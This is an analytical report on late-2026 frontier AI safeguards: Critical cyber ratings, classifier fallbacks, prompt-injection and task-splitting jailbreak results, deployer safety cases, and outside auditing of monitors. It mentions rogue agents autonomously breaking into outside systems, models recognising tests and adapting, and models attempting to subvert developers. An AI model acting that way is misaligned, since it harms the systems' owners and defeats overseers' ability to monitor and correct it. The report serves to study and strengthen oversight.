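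Good behaviour during offline training is also limited evidence, because customers will give the finished model access to the internet and the behaviour may not carry over. The stage between training and release therefore matters more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes containing models during research, then testing their alignment and monitoring them closely while OpenAI's own staff use them, and then protecting against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale after release.

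In August, OpenAI said it was developing tools to find and stop evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. On November 9, it announced Control Room, a system to track and stop AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page. Tracking is as important as stopping because a company needs a complete list of what is running to check its monitoring coverage.

### Releasing a model with a Critical rating

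On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that point until it had worked out further protections, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

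The pause, which OpenAI disclosed on August 18, applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. Eight days later, it described the safeguards as a response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's capabilities.

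Critics thought the pause might have been due earlier. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…*, reported on July 25 that the models behind the break-in might already have crossed the capability threshold. The agents had combined several unknown flaws in real systems without human direction, which supports this view. However, the break-in took hundreds of agents pooling their work, some with far more computing power than OpenAI's products allow, and they broke into only a few systems. The disagreement depends partly on whether a capability rating should describe one agent or a large group. For a safety case, the group matters at least as much as the single agent, because agents can cooperate without anyone intending them to.

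By late October, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. A Critical rating rules out an inability argument, so the case for release had to rest on controls. It needed to support at least these claims:

- General users can't get at the most dangerous cyber capabilities. This depends on classifiers and other blocking safeguards.
- People with fuller access, such as members of the Daybreak Blue programme, use it for defence. This depends on vetting.
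- The model doesn't attack systems on its own initiative. This depends on alignment, monitoring and limits on what the model can reach.
- Nobody steals the weights.

OpenAI had some evidence from the July models that was relevant to the claim about the model's own behaviour. In preliminary tests, those models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software from its products. But this result comes from one kind of evaluation, which OpenAI designed after the incident, and the effect might be smaller for customers who write their own instructions. A safety case for Astra would need the same test on Astra, under the conditions in which customers use it.

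OpenAI could also point to the benefits of release. It expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, which is a good reason to give defenders early access. It is a weaker reason to release the model to everyone, because a general release helps defenders on balance only if the blocking safeguards hold.

Astra may also be harder to monitor than earlier models. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* warns that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor and asks OpenAI not to make the problem worse. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, and Korbak had investigated why monitors had become worse at following the reasoning of Astra-class models. OpenAI's strongest evidence for its monitors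 came from replaying the July incident, which involved earlier models. The first-stage classifiers use a model's internal activity, so they may be less affected than monitors that depend on written reasoning. OpenAI would still have to test both on Astra, because a good result on the July models could overstate how much its monitors catch in a stronger model whose reasoning is harder to follow.

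## July to November 2026: what deployers can see of the controls they rely on

OpenAI could search its records to find which tests it had left unmonitored. A deployer has no such records for its provider's controls, even though its product depends on those controls. The deployed system it buys access to can also behave quite differently from the model alone.

In July, many users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable since it returned from its withdrawal. The software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside tester took a day to find out why. The model was the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic measured such effects itself for the next version, Fable 5.1, and published the results in September.

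### Benchmarks with the safeguards on

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored about five points below Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test's 66 tasks are mostly scientific and technical, such as physics simulations and formal proofs. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so the gap is about twice its standard error. The difference is probably real but could be well above or below five points.

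The safeguards disrupt some kinds of work much more than others. On Toolathlon, a set of office, e-commerce and research tasks, the fallback model did some or all of the work in 11 of 324 trials, and classifiers ended four more. On OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a desktop computer, the model scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened. A deployer can't work out from these figures how much its own work would be disrupted unless that work closely resembles one of the tests.

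Since the summer, Anthropic has reduced false alarms, including those on defensive security work such as patching known flaws and responding to incidents. Fable 5.1's classifier still blocks more of this work than Opus 5's does, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

### Attacks that succeeded through the fallback

The September tests also covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, an email might contain hidden text telling the agent to forward the user's messages. Such an attack harms the user, so deployers and their customers bear the risk.

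The security company Gray Swan ran the first three tests in this table, and Anthropic ran the browser test. The results exclude the effect of the extra detectors Anthropic uses against prompt injection. The approximate figures are derived from Anthropic's totals.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share handled by a fallback model | Attacks that succeeded against the fallback | Attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself |
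|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks on various tasks | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Coding, trained attacker | 95% | 9.77% | None in 369 requests |
| Coding, stronger trained attacker | 64% | Almost 90% | None in 2,826 requests |
| Browser tasks | 16% | About 12% | About 1% |

On known attacks, the fallback made no measurable difference. In the other three tests, most or all of the successful attacks went through the fallback. paddo concludes that the safeguards send the riskiest-looking requests to the least robust model. The attacks probably suited Opus 4.8 better than Fable 5.1, because Gray Swan trained its attackers on earlier Claude models and Anthropic developed its browser attacks on Opus 4.7. This may explain part of the difference, but real attackers can also practise on Opus 4.8.

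Falling back to a weaker model makes sense against a user who wants to build a weapon, because that model has less knowledge to offer. It is a poor defence against prompt injection, where the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent with access to someone's email can forward it whichever model the agent runs on. Anthropic's extra detectors cut the overall attack success rate from 9.26% to 2.05% in one coding test and from 56.87% to 12.80% in the other. In the browser test, no attack succeeded once Anthropic added the detectors and a check on the agent's actions.

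Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried to misuse Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks. In 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, it got no complete working exploit from Fable alone, but it got four by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical parts. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. A deployer whose product handled only Fable's share of the work would have seen nothing suspicious in its logs.

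The fallback also affected alignment scores. In June, Anthropic had reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they were the same model. In September, it ran about 720 automated investigations on each of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with their safeguards on. Fable measured slightly less aligned because its fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. The comparison is not quite like for like. When a classifier stopped Mythos, no other model took over, so there were fewer chances for something to go wrong.

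### What a deployer is told

By autumn, even Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models, had classifiers that could decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the deployer then receives a normal response marked with the refusal and the policy area. If the deployer has turned on automatic fallback, which only some platforms offer, Anthropic marks the response to show what happened.

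A sample refusal in the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the category "cyber" and a one-line explanation. It contains no score, threshold or version number for the classifier. UK AISI notes in the documentation for its testing software that even the category can be missing.

| Question | What a deployer can find out | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | Whether a fallback took over | How close other requests came to triggering one |
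| Why did the system block a request? | Usually the policy area | The score and the threshold |
| How often does the classifier miss attacks? | Results of tests by Anthropic and its contractors | The rate for attacks on the deployer's own product |
| Has the classifier changed? | Larger changes, which Anthropic has announced | Changes that nobody announces |
| Who can read the data? | The general rules for access | The exact criteria for flagging an exchange |

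Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers reached the ceiling of Anthropic's own test of harmful requests, so the published detection results don't show how well the classifiers handle harder requests.

A deployer's own tests can also mislead it. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is harmless. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" as it refines the classifiers. A firm that tests with short questions from a new account may therefore see the model behave differently than it does for customers who upload long files from established accounts.

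The system prompt also affects how often the model responds harmfully. In tests without the production classifiers, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.53% of harmful requests with the claude.ai system prompt and to 94.67% through the API without a system prompt, where harmful responses were about eleven times as common. Many of the failures were harm-reduction advice about drug use that gave too much practical detail. Anthropic publishes the claude.ai prompt, so a deployer can adapt its safety instructions but must then test the adapted version.

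### Thirty days of stored conversations

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies June's 30-day storage rule to all Fable and Mythos models on every platform. One reason it gives is that attackers can send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Software checks the stored data, and staff can read an exchange only through a controlled procedure, for instance after the software has flagged it. A log that reviewers can't alter records each access.

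Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

Where the data is held depends on how the deployer buys the service. Anthropic holds the data of customers who buy from it directly or use its Claude Platform on AWS. The data stays in AWS for customers of Amazon Bedrock, a separate AWS service that offers models from many companies, and in Google Cloud for customers of Google's platform. On Microsoft Foundry, the deployer sets retention for each subscription.

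According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the temporary exception for businesses waiting for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards covers only their own internal applications. A company that sells a product built on Claude needs separate terms before it can extend the exception to its customers. The classifiers still run in real time under the exception, and Anthropic may withdraw it.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's software handles detection and also looks for signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says regulated businesses asked for customer review because their own staff already have clearance to read sensitive material. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that security managers now have to find people to handle the alerts.

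OpenAI, by contrast, promised in August that eligible API customers could use its most advanced models without OpenAI keeping their data (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal, not the text. Customers who combine this system with zero retention must set up storage they control, according to OpenAI's developer documentation.

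The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* objected that outsiders couldn't check the privacy claim until OpenAI published the technical paper it had promised. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* similarly objected that both companies' software has to read the data somewhere to scan it, but neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit of its design.

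### A safety case for a hospital assistant

Suppose a firm sells hospitals an assistant for infection specialists. It runs on Fable 5.1, reads patient records and journal articles, and suggests treatments for a doctor to approve. The firm names Opus 5 as the fallback. The top claim of the firm's safety case is that the assistant, as hospitals use it, does not materially increase the risk of harm to patients or the public.

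The firm can test some supporting claims but can only quote its provider for others. The last column shows whether the provider could undermine each claim without causing a visible failure in the product.

| Claim | Test or quote | Evidence | Could it break silently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are accurate enough for specialists | Test | Doctors grade answers to a fixed set of questions | Yes, if more questions start going to the fallback |
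| The fallback's answers are accurate enough too | Test | The firm sends the same questions straight to Opus 5 | No, as long as the firm chooses the fallback |
| Hidden instructions in documents don't change the advice | Test in part | The firm's own attacks, and Anthropic's results on other tasks | Yes, if more requests go to a less robust model |
| Nobody can use the assistant to develop a biological weapon | Quote | Anthropic's tests of its classifiers | Yes, if Anthropic weakens the biology classifier |
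| Someone notices misuse spread over many requests | Quote, or test if the firm reviews the alerts | Anthropic's terms, or drills with the firm's reviewers | Yes, if the detection software gets worse |
| Patient data stays where the contract allows | Quote in part | Terms of Anthropic and the cloud platform; the firm's settings | Yes, if the terms change and nobody reads them |
| Hospitals can work safely without the assistant | Test | A drill in which the firm switches it off | No, an outage is obvious |

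The firm has no safe way to test the weapons claim directly. Asking for help with a pathogen would violate Anthropic's usage policy, and the firm could lose its account. The firm also probably lacks the experts to judge the answers.

Average accuracy can hide a larger drop on some topics. Suppose Fable answers 95% of questions correctly and Opus 5 answers 88%. If 5% of all questions fall back to Opus 5, overall accuracy is 94.7%, a drop few people would notice. But the biology classifier will mostly flag questions about dangerous pathogens. If 60% of those fall back, accuracy on them is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 88% = 90.8%, and the error rate almost doubles from 5% to 9.2%. The firm should therefore report results by topic and do the most testing on topics that are likely to trigger the classifier.

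A set of harmless but borderline questions could also warn the firm of changes to the classifier. Suppose 120 of 200 such questions normally fall back. A change as large as the one in August, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, would reduce that to about 18, far too big a drop to be chance. The firm wouldn't know whether the classifier had become more precise or just weaker, but it would know that the evidence it quotes might be out of date. It would find out within a day if it ran the questions daily, or in about two weeks on average if it ran them monthly.

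### Silent changes and mistaken assumptions

Fallback markers help only if the provider shows them. In the first version of Fable 5's *System Card*, Anthropic disclosed safeguards that limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing leading AI models. Unlike the model's other safeguards, these would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic soon replaced them with a fallback to an Opus model. Before that change, a deployer working on AI development tools could have received worse answers with nothing in its logs to explain them.

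Gaps can also open because each company thinks another is handling a control. Anthropic runs prompt injection detectors across many of its own products, and a deployer might wrongly assume that they also cover the deployer's own API traffic. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the hospital may expect the firm to review alerts while the firm expects Anthropic to do it.

A settings page can cause the same problem. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock blocks a request if the model requires retention and the customer has forbidden it, so the customer can at least see that failure. But the setting applies to one region at a time, and any region without a setting uses the model's default. If the firm expands to a second region and forgets to configure the setting there, the system can store patient data in that region without showing an error.

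Loss of service is easy to notice but can be hard to prepare for. When the US government stopped Fable 5 in June, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, so customers who had bought the model through Bedrock lost it as well. Buying the same model through a second cloud platform would not have protected them, but Opus 4.8 remained available. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, added that customers who had switched on account-wide data sharing to use Fable needed to switch it off again, since the setting stayed on after the model was withdrawn.

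A backup from another provider avoids this dependence but has different safeguards, so the firm needs evidence about those safeguards before the emergency. The firm should run the tests in the table on the backup too.

Dependence on one control is also a problem for society. If a thousand products rely on the same classifier, a universal jailbreak weakens all of them at once. Their safety cases would rely on the same test results, so together they would provide little more evidence than one. A regulator who reviewed them separately could easily miss this.

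### Reasons for secrecy and central control

Providers have good reasons to keep some details secret. An attacker who knew a classifier's threshold and could see its scores would find it easier to adjust a prompt until it passed. Anthropic wrote in the September system card that it avoids disclosing competitively sensitive information and drawing attention to ways of misusing its models. It also left out two observations by outside testers because it needed the testers' permission to describe them.

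These reasons apply less to notices of change. Attackers who hear that a classifier has become looser could learn when to try again, but they can also find this out by trying, and Anthropic has announced several such changes publicly. Providers should privately tell deployers a few days in advance which subject a change affects and whether to expect more or fewer fallbacks. This would carry little extra risk, and providers could announce urgent fixes afterwards.

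Central control also has advantages. An attacker can spread requests across several accounts and products, and only the provider, or software it supplies, can connect them. A provider can also fix a bypass for every deployer at once, whereas thousands of separate filters would vary in quality and some would never get the fix. The hospital firm can better judge whether an answer is medically sound, but it would probably be poor at detecting a biological weapons project.

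Retention has a commercial cost for providers too. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests, which would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that the rule could hurt its business if competitors did not adopt it. This cost makes it more believable that Anthropic considers the monitoring useful, but is not evidence of how much the monitoring catches.

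### Lessons from car parts and service audits

Other industries have established ways to rely on a component that somebody else built. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, has a method for parts that a supplier develops before it knows which car will use them. Engineers call such a part a safety element out of context.

The supplier of a brake sensor might assume that the car will read the sensor's self-test many times a second and stop relying on the sensor after a fault. The supplier records these assumptions, designs the sensor to be safe if they hold, and passes them to the carmaker, which has to check each one against its own design. If an assumption is false, the companies have to change the car or the sensor, or show that the mismatch is harmless.

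A model provider following this method would state what its classifiers achieve and what it assumes about the deployer. It might assume, for instance, that the deployer:

- can trace a suspicious request to an individual user;
- never retries a blocked request on a model without comparable safeguards;
- has someone review alerts within four hours.

The hospital firm would then have to confirm that it does these things. This would expose most misunderstandings about who is responsible for which safeguards, before the product reached a hospital.

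The method fits a hosted service less well in other respects. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, not with attackers who look for weaknesses. A provider can also change a classifier overnight, while a sensor normally stays the same after delivery. The provider would therefore have to promise limits on change, such as a maximum fallback rate on a published set of harmless medical questions, and warn deployers before exceeding them.

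SOC 2 reports address whether the controls ran. An independent accountant examines a service company's controls against published criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the failures the accountant found.

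SOC 2 reports also list the customer's own duties, known as complementary user entity controls. A payroll company's controls, for example, might protect salary data only if the customer promptly removes the accounts of staff who leave. The equivalent list for Fable could include staffing the alert queue, protecting API keys, and setting retention in every region.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report on classifiers would require the provider to keep a complete list of routes to the model, with records showing which classifiers ran on each and who approved every change. An accountant who compared the list with the records could have found Anthropic's 133 million contractor chats without biology classifiers, if the list included the contractors' route. But the report would cover only a past period, and the provider would describe its own system and choose which optional criteria to include. Even if the records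 showed that a classifier ran on every request as described, it could still miss most attacks.

A list of assumptions would help the hospital firm design its product, and a Type 2 report would give it some evidence that the provider did what it had promised. Neither would replace having outside testers attack the classifiers with enough access to find their weaknesses.

### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build on their models, and to keep it up to date. The Act calls these companies downstream providers and reserves "deployer" for organisations that use a finished system, such as the hospital. The documentation must enable downstream providers to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to meet their own duties under the Act.

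Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, number of parameters, input format and maximum input size, the technical means of integrating the model, and information about the training data. It doesn't explicitly mention classifiers, thresholds, detection rates or notice of changes to safeguards. The Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

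A deployer could still argue that it is entitled to more. Annex XII covers how the model interacts with software that isn't part of it, where applicable, and a classifier that diverts requests is arguably such software. A firm also can't understand the limitations of Fable as a product component without knowing that another model may answer. The provider could reply that Article 53 concerns the model and that the classifiers are part of a separate service. The text allows both readings, but the provider's would exclude much of what a deployer needs for a safety case that relies on safeguards.

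Providers that sign the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice promise to answer downstream providers' requests for further information that is necessary for integrating the model or complying with the Act. They have 14 days to answer, except in unusual circumstances. The hospital firm could use this promise to ask how often harmless clinical questions fall back and how it will learn of changes. It would have a weaker claim to the thresholds, which the provider could withhold as confidential.

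If the assistant counts as a high-risk system, as some medical devices do, and the high-risk rules apply, Article 25 goes further by requiring the firm and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The firm could use that agreement to secure advance notice of classifier changes, a named contact for incidents and a clear division of responsibility for reviewing alerts.

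## September to December 2026: what outside auditors can check

The hospital firm can get its provider to promise that a classifier runs, but it can't inspect the provider's systems to check. An outside auditor might be able to. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and publish what they find. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day. By early December, METR had published an assessment from inside Anthropic, and four organisations had agreed to work at OpenAI on narrower terms than Altman had suggested.

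### Four claims to check

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from an organisation that tests models for deception, recommends that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. A safeguard argument makes at least four claims that an auditor could treat this way:

- The control exists in the configuration that people actually use.
- It covers all the activity that the provider says it covers.
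- It works against capable opponents.
- It hasn't changed since someone tested it.

One false claim can invalidate a safety case's argument. Anthropic's biology classifiers had held up well in tests, but they did not run on its contractors' chats.

| Claim | Best evidence | Access the auditor needs | What stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control exists | Settings on the live servers; a test request that should trigger the control | Configuration records, live tests | Whether the control runs in products the auditor can't use |
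| It covers everything | A full list of routes to the model, compared with the control's own records | Logs, configuration records, staff | Routes that bypass the control |
| It works | Expert attacks, with a record of the effort they took | Heavy query access, a model without safeguards, monitoring alerts | Near misses, and whether monitoring noticed the attack |
| It hasn't changed | Dated versions of each control; a repeat of the original test | Change records, repeated live tests | Changes that nobody announced |

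With query access, an auditor can send requests and read the answers, as any customer can. This can show that something blocked a dangerous question on one account on one day, but not whether the same protection runs in other products or in the tools that contractors use. To check that, the auditor needs the settings that the live servers load, because a policy document only shows what the company meant to do.

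To check that a classifier screens every exchange, an auditor has to sample from a record of all use of the model, such as billing data or the logs of the servers that run it. The classifier's own log contains only the exchanges it screened, so a sample from that log will always show complete coverage. If 1% of a provider's traffic bypasses the classifier, an auditor who picks 300 exchanges at random from the full record has a 95% chance of finding at least one that was never screened. If only 0.1% bypasses it, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 exchanges to get back to 95%. The auditor doesn't have to read any conversations, because the time, the route and the classifier's version number are enough. But the auditor would still miss a copy of the model running on machines outside the record unless a member of staff mentioned it.

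To test whether a control works, an auditor mainly needs good attackers and permission to attack. The auditor could also use the provider's alerts to check whether monitoring detected the attacks. The attacks should come from ordinary accounts, because researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found in August that models behave differently depending on who they believe the user is. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Tests by a company's own staff could therefore make trained refusals look a little stronger than they are for the public. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns of a similar problem in tests for deception, since models increasingly recognise a test and adapt to it.

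An auditor also needs the date of every change, because a provider can alter a classifier several times within a few months, as Anthropic did with Fable's.

Auditors can answer some questions only by talking to staff. For instance, OpenAI's logs probably don't show why staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily."

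### From testing models to reading internal records

In 2025, outside reviewers mostly tested models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had worked with the American and British government AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Outside testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as final release candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the purpose as confirming claims about capabilities and safeguards or adding evidence to them.

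Few organisations could do this work rigorously, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) warned that without technical standards they might design their studies inconsistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published in January, concluded that even the best assessments lacked features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

Government institutes have mostly helped test whether safeguards work. UK AISI found jailbreaks in Fable 5 before its launch, and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested the replacement safeguards. AISI describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Such an evaluation can't show that a classifier covers all traffic or that the classifier will be the same next month.

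The institutes have also depended on the companies' cooperation. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that a US order from June let companies give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, but gave the agencies no authority to block a launch. Days later, the government used export rules to stop Fable 5 anyway.

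METR has had closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices using company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

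METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on November 5 and examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Its finding that the speed-up was significant led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

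METR also had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. This matters more because, as METR says, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

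### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, named four assessors. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages from OpenAI and Apollo Research quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Subject | Time and access | Publication |
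|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | – |
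| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, safety case documents | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own platform for analysing models | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These pilots had barely begun by early December. OpenAI says the pilots focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they mostly leave out the classifiers that screen customers' requests.

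Two of the pilots come close to testing the claims above about internal safeguards. Apollo Research will assess, among other things, whether models have attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to say confidently that this has never happened. Nobody can say that about activity that no monitor recorded, so Apollo Research will have to ask how much activity the monitors cover. METR recently stress-tested an OpenAI monitor and has preliminarily agreed with OpenAI on another such test, which would provide evidence about whether the monitor works.

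Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

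OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This is reasonable for a pilot. But an auditor asking why staff let a run continue would want to read the messages staff sent one another at the time, and under these terms the auditor would see them only if OpenAI volunteered them.

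Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another model used only internally, it would tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which receives the unredacted report, but could not tell the public. Transluce will also disclose which requests for access OpenAI granted or declined.

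Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which nobody forced on OpenAI, but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

Just Security's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (October 2026) raises "inconvenient questions" about who selects, pays and limits reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI usually do so themselves. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who enter its offices. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, although since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the external reviewers of its Risk Reports.

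Payment arrangements vary more. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture, but said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's pilot looks much like contract work, and he relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

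More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. They want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work, and funding that continues even if the findings are unflattering. They would allow redactions only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is looser because it lets OpenAI request the redaction of any non-public information, though it does meet the signatories' demand for direct contact with a company's oversight body.

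The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points to shared funders and to people who have moved between the Forum's twelve members and AI companies. One member's chief executive, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that the Forum's AEF-1 standard doesn't check for recent jobs at the company, past consulting or pending job offers. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

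Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules that apply to accountants. He adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

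The best evidence on the other side is that METR publicly criticised the rigour of Anthropic's February Risk Report, and Anthropic still gave it wider access in October. That doesn't settle the matter, because a reviewer always has future contracts to consider. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. Transluce, for instance, plans a broader assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have yet to finalise the terms. An evaluator in that position might soften a report without being asked.

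Embedding evaluators may add to the pressure. An evaluator who works in the company's building can talk to staff but may also come to like them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in an interview with Krywko. Rotating evaluators would help. It would also help if a public body chose them and guaranteed their funding for several years, because the company could not then replace a critical reviewer or stop paying one. Both remedies need more qualified people than the field seems to have.

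### Evidence that has to stay secret

Some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. A list of products that a classifier doesn't cover would show attackers which to use, and logs contain customers' conversations. In its October announcement, Anthropic also cited commercially sensitive information, such as details of its computing power and training.

A confidential audit removes much of the conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny, since the auditor sees the evidence and the public hears the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines auditing this way and proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. METR's six-week pilot at Anthropic shows that confidential review with deep access is possible, but it is much closer to the lower end of that scale.

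Secrecy is also easier to justify for some kinds of evidence than others. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help a competitor, but the statement "99.8% of last month's traffic passed through the biology classifier" would not help anyone build a better model. If the missing 0.2% is a weakness that attackers could use, the auditor can delay publishing the figure until the provider has fixed the weakness.

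Tamper-evident logs would let an auditor rely on records that the provider keeps. The software computes a short fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the provider sends the latest fingerprint to an auditor each day, it can't rewrite last month's log unnoticed. The log itself can stay secret. Public logs of websites' security certificates already use a similar technique.

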